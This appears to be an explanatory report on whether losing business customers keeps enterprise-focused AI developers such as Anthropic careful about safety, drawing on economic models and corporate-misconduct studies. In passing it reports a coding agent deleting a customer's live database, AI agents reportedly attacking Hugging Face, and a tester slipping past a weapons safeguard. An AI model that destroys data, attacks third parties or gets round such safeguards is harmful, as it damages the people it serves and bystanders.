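# Does reputational discipline work on AI developers who sell mainly to businesses?

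## What is reputational discipline, and which AI developers sell mainly to businesses?

Reputational discipline is the pressure a company feels to behave well because it expects to lose customers, funding or staff if people learn of its misconduct. A restaurant that poisons its diners can expect to lose customers, and a manufacturer that falsifies its accounts can expect lenders to charge it higher interest. Both can happen without an inspector or a judge. Economists have studied the effect mostly by measuring what companies lost after frauds, pollution, product recalls and data breaches.

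Reputational discipline does not fit AI developers neatly. Some of them earn most of their money from other companies, which often resell the AI or build it into other products. A person harmed by a failure may never have paid the developer or even heard of it.

### What counts as a reputational loss

Suppose a company's market value falls by $100 million after a scandal. It pays a $20 million fine, settles with the victims for $30 million and spends $10 million on repairs. These costs account for $60 million of the fall. The remaining $40 million is the reputational loss, which is roughly what investors think the company will lose because people stop dealing with it or ask for better terms. After an accounting fraud, the reputational loss also excludes the part of the fall that only corrects a share price inflated by the false accounts.

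Reputational discipline is different from moral disapproval. People can disapprove of a firm and still buy from it for years, or drop it without disapproving of it at all. If a payroll provider gets the wages wrong two months running, its client will look for another provider, whether or not the client's finance director is angry. It is enough that the bad news changes what customers expect from the next delivery and that they protect themselves, even if they don't intend to punish the firm.

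It follows that if customers learn nothing from a piece of misconduct about how the firm will treat *them*, self-protection gives them no reason to leave. So it matters a great deal whether the victim was a trading partner or a third party. A trading partner (called a "second party" in some of the literature) is anyone who chooses to deal with the firm, whether as a customer, supplier, investor, lender or employee. A third party has no dealings with the firm but is hurt anyway. For example, a bakery's regular customer is its trading partner, while a cyclist hit by the bakery's van is a third party. If the customer finds glass in her bread, she can switch to another bakery, but the cyclist has no purchases to withdraw. Studies of older industries mostly find that firms lose little trade when they harm third parties.

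### How businesses buy AI

In the simplest arrangement, the staff seat, an employer pays a monthly fee for each employee to use a chatbot or coding tool. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company that makes the Claude models, a standard team seat costs $20 a month with annual billing, and the consulting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees.

Most of the money comes instead from pay-per-use access. The customer's software sends text to the model over an API (an interface through which one program calls another), and the customer pays by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. Sacra lists Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, and the stronger Opus 5.5 at twice those prices. The bill depends on how much work the model does, not how many people use it. An agent, a model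 that carries out a long task on its own, may call the model many times while it reads code, edits files and runs tests, so a customer with a small staff can run up a very large bill.

Businesses can also buy a model from a cloud platform. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Claude to companies that already rent computing from them, so the buyer doesn't have to set up a new supplier. A software firm can also build the model into its own product. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) gives the examples of the code editor Cursor and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which both let users choose between Claude and models from OpenAI and Google.

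A single sale can combine several of these routes. For example, a software company might buy access to Claude through Amazon, build a tool for handling requests for prior authorisation (a health insurer's advance approval of a treatment), and sell the tool to an insurer. If the tool wrongly turns down a patient, there are four separate deals between her and Anthropic: hers with the insurer, the insurer's with the software company, the software company's with Amazon, and Amazon's with Anthropic. She can complain to the insurer, but her complaint will cost Anthropic money only if the insurer traces the error to the tool, the software company traces it to the model, and one of them moves its spending elsewhere instead of adding a human checker or rewriting the instructions.

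By contrast, someone who pays for her own chatbot subscription buys directly from the developer, sees any fault herself and can cancel the same day.

### Where the money comes from

Here, an enterprise-focused developer is one that earns most of its revenue from business customers. Anthropic is the clearest large example. *Meet the father of Claude*, investor research from InterCapital with figures up to May 2026, puts the business share of its revenue at about 85%. The company's own accounts instead divide revenue by how customers pay. Sacra reports that usage fees brought in $26.3 billion (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%) in the first nine months of 2026. Payment type doesn't exactly match customer type, because employers buy subscriptions for their staff and a lone programmer can pay by the token. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn,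 2026) attributes the usage fees to enterprise customers, so both measures put the business share well above half. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company sells no advertising.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leans the other way. InterCapital describes its revenue as the inverse of Anthropic's, with consumers dominating. That fits what Sacra reports: more than a billion people a week were using ChatGPT by August 2026, and OpenAI had begun to test advertisements in the free version and the cheap Go plan. Still, it would be a mistake to file OpenAI as a consumer company and leave it there. It was ahead of Anthropic in business customers until April 2026, by the count that Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) takes from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and so can see what its client firms pay for. (Ramp's clients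 are not a cross-section of all businesses, and a count of customers is not a count of dollars.)

Google fits neither description well. It runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. It also sells its Gemini models to companies through its cloud, builds them into Search, Android and its office software, and by Sacra's figures had more than a billion monthly users of the Gemini app in August 2026. Any exact percentage for Gemini would be artificial, because a company that pays for Google's office software is paying for email and storage along with the AI. Customers could lose faith in Gemini without affecting much of Google's income, which matters for reputational discipline. Anthropic has no comparable income to fall back on. Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, was at the consumer end of the range and earned its money from individuals through subscriptions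 and advertising.

| Developer | Main source of revenue | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Businesses, mostly through usage fees | About 85% from businesses (InterCapital); 79% usage fees (Sacra) |
| OpenAI | Consumers, with a large business side | "Consumer-dominated" (InterCapital) |
| Google | Advertising; sells AI to both groups | One of the biggest advertising businesses (Rijo) |
| Character.AI | Individual users | Subscriptions and advertising |

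Much more detail is available for Anthropic than for the others because a company must publish a prospectus before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed one on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter figures a week later. According to Sacra's summary, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the twelve months to the end of September. Together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Some 40 million smaller customers supplied the other 26%, an average of around $230 each. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, counts nearly 2,000 customers that pay $1 million or more a year and 250 that pay $10 million or more.

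The five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $8 billion. That is roughly as much as the 40 million small accounts provided together.

Anthropic's revenue has become slightly less concentrated. In 2025, two customers that Anthropic did not name each accounted for 12% of revenue, while no customer exceeded 10% in the first nine months of 2026 (McEachran, 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). Sacra's figure for all other customers implies that the top five's share had fallen to 21% by the third quarter. 程 reports that some investors have guessed the two 2025 customers were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, but nobody has confirmed this.

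Kahn finds that many of these customers' contracts let them cut their usage or terminate with little or no notice. Sacra puts the revenue that customers had committed to but Anthropic had not yet booked at $13.8 billion at the end of September. That is less than the $17 billion in revenue that Nolan (2026) reports for the previous three months in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Nolan also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, so a sudden loss of customers would leave it with very large bills and less revenue to pay them. If fear of losing business customers can influence any AI developer, it should influence Anthropic. Whether customers could easily leave in practice, and whether a safety failure would make them want to, are separate questions.

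By McEachran's figures, 48% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September 2026 came through cloud providers. Fried observes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are at once Anthropic's resellers, investors, computing suppliers and competitors. Anthropic (2026) announced that Google and Microsoft were also among the seven companies that bought a further $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. So for almost half of its sales, the company nearest to the customer also has a stake in Anthropic's share price. It's unclear how this affects reputational discipline, because a reseller with a rival model has a reason to let customers drift towards that model, but as a shareholder it also has a reason not to alarm them.

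Anthropic's stock began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day at $83 a share. Researchers usually measure a reputational loss with an event study, which estimates how far a share price moves on news beyond what the wider market would predict. Anthropic had no public share price before 19 November, so estimates of what an earlier incident cost the company have to rely on sales, contracts and customer surveys. Even now, a 2% reaction to a safety report could easily be missed, because the stock can move much more than that in a few hours on no particular news. On the first day the shares opened at $111.50 and were back to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

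### Who gets hurt

A safety failure is an event in which an AI system, or its developer's handling of it, causes or nearly causes harm. The term covers both a ruined database and a leaked recipe for a poison, but customers may react differently to each. Customers mostly act to protect themselves, so it is most useful to sort failures by who gets hurt.

- (a) The business customer. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, which sells tools for building software, deleted the live database of an entrepreneur who was using it to build an application.
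- (b) The customer's own users. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. He could not, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate him.
- (c) Strangers. In August 2026 The Information reported an independent investigation's finding that hundreds of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the target of those agents and not the buyer of their work.
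- (d) Nobody yet. A tester finds a form of words that gets a model past its safeguard against giving weapons advice, and the developer closes the gap before anyone uses it.

When a failure hurts the business customer, the organisation harmed is also the one paying the developer, so it disciplines the developer directly by protecting itself. When a failure hurts the customer's users, the customer suffers indirectly, through complaints, refunds and damage to its own reputation. How much of that reaches the developer depends on the chain of deals between them. When a failure hurts strangers, the customer only learns about it. A bank that uses OpenAI's models to draft letters lost nothing when agents attacked Hugging Face, and had reason to react only if it concluded that similar agents might misbehave inside its own systems. The customer may never learn about a near miss or a weak safeguard,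 because often only the developer knows.

These groups can overlap. A stolen model or a poorly guarded agent can hurt both a customer and a stranger, and such a case counts under each group it hurts. A weak safeguard belongs under "nobody yet" until somebody exploits it.

Sorting by victim also leaves out the customers who cause the harm. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its usage policies or terms of service. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means querying a model an immense number of times to train another model on its answers. Distillation mainly harms Anthropic commercially, so the figure doesn't measure dangerous use. But enforcing the rules against these customers costs the developer sales, as Sacra notes, and customers who misuse a model have reason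 to leave when its safeguards are strong rather than when they are weak.

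## Under what conditions does the threat of losing customers keep a seller careful?

The threat of losing customers can keep a seller honest without courts, but only if those customers are profitable enough to be worth keeping. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) reaches this result in a model where no court enforces promises about quality. The model otherwise favors buyers by assuming that everyone knows which firm made what, that customers share information without expense or effort, and that any firm cheating one customer loses all of them in the next period.

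Sellers may cheat even in this market if competition has pushed the price of a good product down to what it costs to make. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. If it secretly makes a cheaper version and sells it at the full price, it profits for at least one period. Buyers who understand this will pay only for the lowest quality, and nobody will make anything better. To prevent this, buyers have to pay a premium that the firm would lose if they left. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that customers pay for good behaviour.

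Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived the premium that each level of quality requires. The working paper behind it, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the formula:

price = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*₀)

Here *c* is the cost of the good product, *c*₀ is the cost of the worst version the firm could sell instead, and *r* is the interest rate over the time buyers take to find out. Suppose the good product costs 100, the bad one costs 60, and buyers find out after a year in which money earns 10%. The price has to be at least 104. At that price, a firm that cheats makes 44 once (104 − 60), while an honest firm makes 4 a year starting now, which is also worth 44 in total at 10% interest. Anything that improves the worst version reduces the temptation to cheat. If the law banned the version that costs 60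 and the next worst cost 80, a price of 102 would be enough.

The premium has to be much larger when defects are hard to notice. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may not be able to judge even after the purchase. If buyers have only a one-in-ten chance of noticing a defect in any year, the formula gives a price of 140.

Large margins ought to attract new firms that compete them away. Klein and Leffler answer that firms compete by sinking money into things that lose their value if customers leave, such as advertising, specialised equipment and long contracts with suppliers. These act as collateral, and Anthropic's spending commitments partly resemble them because the company would still owe the money if its customers left. However, other firms also want computing capacity and might take over some of what Anthropic has committed to buy.

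### A condition with numbers

The argument can be reduced to a rough test. Care pays if

saving from skimping < *p* × *s* × *V*

where *p* is the chance that skimping leads to a failure that customers see and trace to the firm, *s* is the share of future profit the firm would then lose, and *V* is what all its future profit is worth today. If profit stays the same every year, *V* is the yearly profit divided by the discount rate (the rate at which the firm marks down money it will receive later).

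A hypothetical developer that earns 1,000 a year and discounts at 10% has a *V* of 10,000. It could save 200 by skipping a round of safety tests. If *p* is 0.3 and *s* is 5%, the expected loss from skipping them is 0.3 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 150, so the developer does better by skipping the tests. If customers would take away 20% of its future profit instead of 5%, the expected loss is 600, and it does better by running them.

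Growth makes customers more valuable. If the developer expects profit to grow by 5% a year, *V* becomes 1,000 divided by 0.05 (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or 20,000. Even the mild reaction, with *s* at 5%, then costs the developer 300, which is enough to deter it. Klein and Leffler make the same point about firms with growing demand, which need a smaller premium to stay honest. Expected growth should also help deter AI developers, whose value depends largely on business they don't have yet.

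However, a growing market also gives firms more reason to race. Suppose that skipping the tests would let the developer release its model a month before a rival and win new customers worth 700. The gain from skimping is then 900 instead of 200, and an expected loss of 600 no longer deters the developer. If faster growth doubles the value of all customers, the expected loss rises to 1,200 but the gain rises to 1,600, so the developer still comes out ahead by skimping.

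Economists have reached different conclusions about whether competition helps. *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality* (Kranton, 2003) found that competition for market share can eliminate the premium that makes a good reputation worth keeping. *Reputation and Competition* (Hörner) found that competition makes good firms work harder because disappointed customers can switch to rivals. The two results are compatible, because Kranton's kind of competition lowers *V* and Hörner's raises *s*. Discipline should work best where customers can choose among several capable suppliers that still earn decent margins, and a price war would weaken it.

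The threat also depends on the firm expecting to stay in business. If everyone knew when a firm would close, no premium could keep it honest in its last period. Customers would then pay only for minimum quality in that period, so the firm would have no premium to lose by cheating in the period before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler note that the premium can still work if nobody knows when the firm will close. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics*, similarly found that declining firms stop investing in quality as their reputation nears the point where they would leave the market. In *Reputation for Quality* (2009), they found that when customers learn about quality mainly from bad news, the incentive to invest grows with the firm's reputation. Customers probably learn about AI safety this way, so the threat would be weakest for the developers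 they have most reason to worry about.

### What customers have to know, and what they can do

*p* is high only if customers observe the failure and trace it to the supplier. *s* is high only if they expect to be hurt themselves and have a better alternative. Because the terms multiply, a high value for one can't make up for a zero in another. If nobody hears of a failure, the seller loses no customers over it, however many would have left had they known.

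| Who gets hurt | Do customers observe it? | Can they trace it to the developer? | Do they expect to be hurt? | Is there somewhere better to go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The business customer | Nearly always | Usually, if it buys directly | Yes | Yes, if a rival is safer and moving is cheap |
| The customer's own users | Only if users complain | Often hard, since the fault may lie in the customer's own software | Yes, through refunds and complaints | Perhaps, but adding a human check may be cheaper |
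| Strangers | Only through news or disclosure | Only if someone investigates | Only if they use AI in a similar way | Only if rivals are less likely to do the same |
| Nobody yet | Rarely | Rarely, unless the developer tells them | Hard for them to judge | Hard to know without comparable tests of rivals |

Failures that hurt the business customer come closest to meeting all four conditions. The entrepreneur whose database Replit's agent deleted could see the damage and knew whose tool had caused it. But if a tool like that runs on another company's model, the model's developer is one sale removed from the angry customer.

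When an AI developer's product harms third parties, how much reason a customer has to worry depends largely on how it uses AI. The attack on Hugging Face mattered little to a bank that used AI to draft letters, but a software company that let OpenAI's agents work overnight on its servers had good reason to worry.

Developers often decide whether anyone hears of their near misses and weak safeguards. In November 2025, after Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in a large hacking operation, the Takshashila Institution's *AI Safety is a Market Failure* (2025) argued that a company that reports misuse risks its valuation and reputation while its silent competitors go unpunished. Fear of losing customers gives a developer a reason to lower *p* by preventing failures, but also by keeping quiet about them or not looking for them. The same commentary asked whether Anthropic's incentives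 would be different if it were a listed company, as it now is.

The last column depends partly on switching costs, which are the money, time and risk involved in changing supplier. High switching costs lower *s* even when the customer is angry and a better product exists.

### A model of developers, users and the news

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal model of how news about AI developers might discipline them. The model has no regulator or courts. Each developer makes either a safe product, at extra cost, or an unsafe one, and each user either adopts the product or refuses it. A user gains from adopting a safe product and loses a larger amount from adopting an unsafe one. The developer earns money from adoption in both cases.

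Users can't see which product they are getting. They can adopt every time, refuse every time, follow a free news source that is right half the time, or pay for a careful one that is right 90% of the time in the main runs. Over many rounds, strategies that earn more become more common among users and among developers.

In this model, news coverage could sustain safe development only if safety and careful news were both cheap enough. With revenue of 0.4 per adoption, safe development failed once safety cost the developer more than about 0.25 or careful news cost the user more than about 0.35. Where safe development survived, it tended to come and go. Careful news made unsafe products unprofitable, so users stopped paying for news and adopted every product. Unsafe developers then took advantage of them, which made careful news worth buying again.

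The outcome also depended on the starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6% of them ended with every developer unsafe and every user refusing to adopt. This result may be too pessimistic, because in simulations of smaller populations, where players occasionally tried a different strategy at random, the market repeatedly left that state.

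The model's other assumptions favor reputational discipline. The news always names the right developer, the harm always falls on the user, and refusing carries no penalty. Three of the four conditions therefore hold by assumption, and only observation is in doubt. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues say that studying harm to wider society would require a substantially different model, so their results don't extend to failures that hurt people other than the user.

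*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can check on developers themselves, at a cost, and developers who face a penalty for unsafe products. In one set of simulations, the penalty was only a fifth of the cost of safety, but developers still became safe when checking was cheap. When checking cost as much as safety, they swung between safe and unsafe. When it cost twice as much, users gave up checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. The paper concludes that safe and widely used AI needs both penalties larger than the cost of safety and checks that users can afford at least occasionally. Large business customers can afford more checking than individual subscribers, but they have more reason to check whether the model works for them than whether it could help a stranger build a weapon.

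### When a whole industry shares one reputation

A failure can also change what customers think of AI in general. Klein and Leffler note that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, all firms in the industry share the lost sales, and quality declines. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) studies the more common case in which people know something about an individual's record, but not enough, and so judge the individual partly by their group.

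Suppose there are ten developers like the invented one above, each with a *V* of 10,000, and a failure at one of them would make customers buy 5% less from all ten. With *p* at 0.3, the careless developer faces an expected loss of 150. Its nine rivals together face an expected loss of 1,350, which the careless developer has no reason to consider. Customers who leave also don't switch to a safer developer, because they no longer believe that any developer is safer.

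A damaged group reputation can last a long time. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole 1993, working-paper version) describes how a single burst of corruption can leave a group corrupt for good. People suspect newcomers because of what earlier members did, so newcomers gain little from honesty and become corrupt as well. A short crackdown doesn't reverse this. If AI followed the same pattern, a careful developer entering the market after a run of scandals would struggle to charge extra for safety, because buyers wouldn't believe its product was safer.

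Some groups can protect their reputation by expelling careless members. In Tirole's example, a car buyer doesn't know which worker built the car, but the manufacturer does and can fire a careless worker before the brand suffers. No one can expel a developer from the AI industry, but a cloud platform or software company can drop a model whose faults are hurting its own reputation, provided it can tell that the model was at fault.

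### Rare catastrophes

Reputation works by letting customers learn from a seller's record, but that record contains very little information about rare events. Suppose that skipping a precaution raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over ten years, a careful developer has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and a careless one has a 99.0% chance. A customer who started out 50% sure that a developer was careful would be 50.2% sure after ten clean years. *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (Atkeson, Hellwig and Ordoñez, 2011) shows that in the extreme case where buyers learn nothing about firms' investments in quality, no firm invests. Customers could learn more from near misses and test results, but developers can keep those to themselves most easily.

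The loss that customers can impose is also limited. A firm can't lose more than all of its future profit, so *s* can't exceed 100%, however bad the catastrophe. For the invented developer with a *V* of 10,000, skipping the precaution adds 0.0009 to the yearly chance of losing everything, which is an expected loss of 9 a year. If the catastrophe would do 1,000,000 worth of harm, the expected harm is 900 a year. A precaution that cost 50 a year would be well worth taking, but the fear of losing customers would justify spending only 9 on it. Liability law has a similar limit when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the damages a court could order. And if a catastrophe ruined the customers as well, they couldn't punish the developer by switching to another seller.

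## How large are the reputational losses after corporate misconduct?

When US authorities act against a company for falsifying its accounts, its shares fall by an average of 38% over the days when the news comes out. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) attributes about two-thirds of the money lost to reputation and less than a tenth to fines and damages. If customers and investors punished unsafe AI as heavily, AI developers would have good reason to fear their reaction even without a regulator. But researchers can't observe reputational losses directly. They estimate them by subtracting other losses from the total, so any error in those figures carries over into the estimate.

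### Finding the loss by subtraction

The researcher starts by listing the days on which investors learned something new. News of misconduct usually comes out in pieces. A company might admit to an error in its accounts, announce months later that a regulator is investigating, and settle with its shareholders years after that.

For each of those days, the researcher calculates the abnormal return, the part of the share's movement that isn't due to the wider market. Karpoff and colleagues subtract the market's return from the firm's. If a share falls 27% on a day when the market falls 2%, the abnormal return is −25%.

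The dollar loss is the abnormal return multiplied by the firm's market value the day before. A firm worth $1 billion loses $250 million if its abnormal return is -25%. If news of an investigation later takes another 10% off the remaining $750 million, the loss grows by $75 million, to $325 million.

The researcher then subtracts fines and damages. Investors estimate these when the news breaks, but nobody records their estimates, so Karpoff and colleagues use the fines authorities later imposed and the settlements that ended the lawsuits, although some firms paid less. This works on average as long as investors don't consistently overestimate or underestimate these amounts.

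When a firm has falsified its accounts, estimating the reputational loss also requires subtracting the value that the false figures had added to its shares. Suppose a firm has book assets of $100 and investors value each dollar of them at $1.50, so the firm is worth $150. If its managers invent another $10 of assets, its value rises to $165. When the truth comes out, the shares should lose that $15 even if nobody thinks any worse of the firm. To estimate this correction, Karpoff and colleagues multiplied each firm's largest one-year asset write-off after the false accounting ended by the typical ratio of market value to book value in its industry.

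The remainder is the reputational loss. It includes lost trade and worse terms, as well as the time managers spend on the investigation and the cost of new controls. The last two are, strictly speaking, repair costs, but Karpoff and colleagues don't measure them separately.

### Fraud and false accounts

The best-known early estimate comes from *The Reputational Penalty Firms Bear from Committing Criminal Fraud* (Karpoff and Lott, 1993), which studied 132 cases of alleged or actual corporate fraud from 1978 to 1987. According to a University of Washington summary, the firms lost an average of $60.8 million in share value, and fines, damages and other legal costs explained only about $3.3 million (5.5%) of that. Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs. They did not subtract the share value lost when false accounts were corrected, so their figure is probably too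 high for firms that had exaggerated their profits.

The 2008 study added that subtraction and used a much larger sample, all 585 firms that faced federal enforcement actions over false accounts from 1978 to 2002. Shares fell most on the first news, with an average one-day abnormal return of −25%. Platinum Software's shares, for example, fell 64% when it announced that four top officers were leaving and that it would have to restate its results. Shares fell another 14% on average when an investigation was later announced.

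Karpoff and colleagues had both share prices and accounts for 384 of the firms. Adding up the abnormal returns for each firm gave an average fall of 38%. Together the firms lost $152.5 billion, of which the study attributes $101.5 billion to reputation. Here is what the averages would mean for a firm worth $1 billion:

| Part of the fall | Share of the loss | Loss for a $1 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
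| Corrected accounts | 24.5% | $93 million |
| Fines and damages | 8.8% | $34 million |
| Reputation | 66.6% | $253 million |
| Total | 100% | About $380 million |

For each dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, plus 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

The $253 million is a rough guide, because it combines two kinds of average. The 38% is an average that weights every firm equally, and the median firm lost less, about 30%. The percentages in the table come from pooling all the dollars lost, so the largest firms dominate them. The average firm lost $397 million, but the median firm lost only $21 million. With medians throughout, reputation accounts for 92% of the loss, mainly because the share from correcting the accounts falls to 8%, and partly because the typical firm faced no fine or damages.

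Research and development spending was associated with a larger reputational loss, both in dollars and as a share of the firm's total loss. Youth was clearly associated only with a larger dollar loss, and large intangible assets, such as patents and brands, only with a larger share. Karpoff and colleagues expected research spending and intangible assets to matter because such firms rely more on promises that are hard to write into a contract. A company like Anthropic is young, spends money on research and has large intangible assets.

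### What the remainder can hide

Anything the researcher misses or measures badly ends up in the remainder. To see how much this matters, Karpoff and colleagues estimated the correction in two ways for the same 47 firms. Reputation made up 47% of the loss when they used write-offs and 72% when they used restated earnings. For the $1 billion firm, that would be $179 million or $274 million. The main results use write-offs, which gave the lower figure in this check.

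A larger error could come from investors' hopes for growth. In the example above, the firm's value fell from $165 to $150 because investors stopped paying for $10 of imaginary assets. But suppose the false accounts had also made the firm seem to be growing quickly. Once investors see that it isn't, they might pay only $1.20 for each dollar of real assets instead of $1.50. The firm is then worth $120, and the correction is $45 instead of $15.

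If the true correction were three times the estimate for every firm, reputation would account for less than a fifth of the total loss instead of two-thirds. Karpoff and colleagues tested a smaller error by raising the market-to-book ratio by half, and the reputational loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. This suggests that reputational losses would remain large despite moderate errors, but the test doesn't measure how far investors' expectations of growth fell.

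Other bad news can come out on the same day as the misconduct. When Platinum Software's shares fell 64%, investors were reacting to the loss of four senior people as well as to the false accounts. The subtraction does not separate the effect of losing a management team from the reputational loss.

For 78 of the 384 firms, the remainder was zero or negative. A negative remainder probably means that the other terms were wrong, since otherwise it would mean that the scandal improved the firm's reputation. Random errors tend to cancel out across hundreds of firms, but an error in the same direction at most firms, such as ignoring lower growth expectations, does not.

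Some of the errors make the estimate too low. The cases lasted more than 50 months on average, but Karpoff and colleagues counted share-price losses only on days with specific announcements. If news leaked out earlier, they missed the fall in share price that followed the leak. Counting every day would have created a worse problem, because 34% of the firms filed for bankruptcy during the study period, and all of their share-price losses would have been attributed to the misconduct.

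Many firms also left the stock exchange before their cases ended, so they had no share price to react to later bad news. Among the 194 firms that survived, reputation made up an even larger share of the losses, 73%, which suggests that the large losses were not simply due to firms that would have failed anyway.

The sample also includes only firms that got caught. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), doesn't report investigations it drops. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier findings that a firm's distance from an SEC office and the career interests of the SEC's lawyers influence which cases it pursues. If a steep fall in the share price also attracts the SEC's attention, the sample will contain too many firms with large losses.

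Before misconduct comes to light, a firm's expected reputational loss is the full loss multiplied by the chance of discovery. In the 2008 study, the number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts, which gives a very rough estimate of that chance. With a 40% chance of discovery, a reputational loss of $253 million becomes an expected loss of about $101 million. An AI developer that doesn't disclose its near misses may face a much lower chance of discovery.

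### Did customers actually leave?

A fall in the share price reflects what investors expect customers to do, and investors can be wrong. Alexander (1999), in *On the Nature of the Reputational Penalty for Corporate Crime*, looked for more direct evidence in cases of public companies accused of federal crimes. She often found reports that customers had ended or suspended their dealings with the firm, and that managers and employees had left. These reports were more common when the victims were customers, as in fraud, than when they were third parties, as in environmental crime.

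Alexander also found more of these reports in cases where the share price had dropped significantly at the first news. This supports the share-price studies, since it suggests that investors were reacting to something customers really did. But it doesn't confirm the size of the losses, because a report that a customer has left doesn't show how much it used to spend, and a customer that suspends its orders may come back. Public reports probably also miss customers that quietly buy a little less the following year.

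In her study, offences that harmed private parties but not the government tended to lead to civil lawsuits or market penalties instead of criminal charges. A sample of criminal cases will therefore miss many disputes in which a supplier let down a business customer and the two settled between themselves.

Profits are another way to check for reputational losses. Murphy, Shrieves and Tibbs (2009), in *Understanding the Penalties Associated with Corporate Misconduct*, examined reported earnings and analysts' forecasts around allegations of misconduct. Earnings fell, and the firms became riskier, as measured by how much their share prices moved and how far analysts disagreed. The size of these changes depended somewhat on the measure, but they were consistently larger when the offence was against someone who dealt with the firm than when it was against a third party. A fall in reported earnings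 isn't a purely reputational loss, because fines and lawyers' fees also reduce profit.

*Corporate Fraud and the Consequences of Securities Class Action Litigation* found that the share prices of firms sued by investors fell 12.3% on average, and that the loss had not reversed up to three years later. Investor panic is an unlikely explanation, because prices should then have recovered once it became clear that customers were staying. But a lasting fall could also come from damages or from a more realistic view of the business.

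Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting scandal, shows how quickly business customers can leave. Karpoff pointed out in the University of Washington summary that Enron still reported a profit of $880 million for 2000 after restating its accounts. He argued that the company had a profitable core even if half of that profit was false. It failed because firms that bought and sold electricity no longer trusted it to honour its deals.

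However, Enron's trading partners had a special reason to hurry, because they stood to lose what Enron owed them if it ran out of money. A company that uses an AI model to summarise documents has no such reason to leave overnight, because a scandal at the model's developer doesn't make the summaries any worse.

### Studies that find little or no reputational loss

*How Much Do Corporate Defendants Really Lose?* (Haslem, Hutton and Smith, 2017) found much less encouraging results in 83,260 lawsuits in US federal courts. Companies lost market value when someone sued them, but except in lawsuits by investors, Haslem and colleagues could explain these losses by factors other than reputation, such as media coverage, the expectation of more lawsuits and the company's willingness to settle. Several indirect measures of reputation supported the same conclusion. This matters for AI because most people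 harmed by a safety failure would not be suing as investors.

If firms with more coverage lose more value, this may be partly because more of their customers found out about the misconduct. Treating coverage as an alternative to reputation could therefore hide some of the reputational loss. Expected further lawsuits are a better objection, because they are a legal cost that a simple subtraction would count as reputational loss.

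Another possible reason for the small losses is that most lawsuits are weak evidence that the company did anything wrong. Donelson, Kartapanis and Yust (2024), in *The merits of securities litigation and corporate reputation*, studied lawsuits by investors and found that over 70% had little merit, meaning the court would dismiss them or the company would settle for a nuisance payment. They measured reputation with *Fortune* magazine's list of most admired companies instead of share prices. They found that companies' reputations suffered after lawsuits with merit, most of all after the strongest ones, but found no damage after lawsuits with little merit.

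If other kinds of lawsuit are similar, an average across tens of thousands of them could hide real losses in the serious cases. However, a company can fall in a magazine's ranking of admired companies without losing any customers.

Studies can also find small losses because they start counting too late. The 2014 study of databases compared four popular sources of misconduct cases with 1,099 case histories its team had compiled by hand. Depending on the database, the first recorded date came an average of 150 to 1,017 days after the public first learned of the misconduct. A researcher who relied on those dates would understate the first day's fall in share price by 56% to 73%. The published version, *Proxies and databases in financial misconduct research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2017), used 1,243 case histories and showed that results can depend on which database a researcher uses.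 Investors often sue after the bad news has come out, so a study that measures the fall on the day of the lawsuit can miss most of it.

Bad dates can't explain every small loss, though. In *Foreign Bribery*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2017) studied firms that US authorities had caught paying bribes abroad, and found that the average reputational loss was negligible. The bribes helped win projects that were still worth having after the expected penalties, and even the firms that got caught did not lose money on average. The same researchers had found very large reputational losses after false accounting, so their method probably doesn't produce large losses regardless of the offence. The difference between the two results also means that the figures for false accounting don't apply to misconduct in general.

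### What share prices can reveal about AI developers

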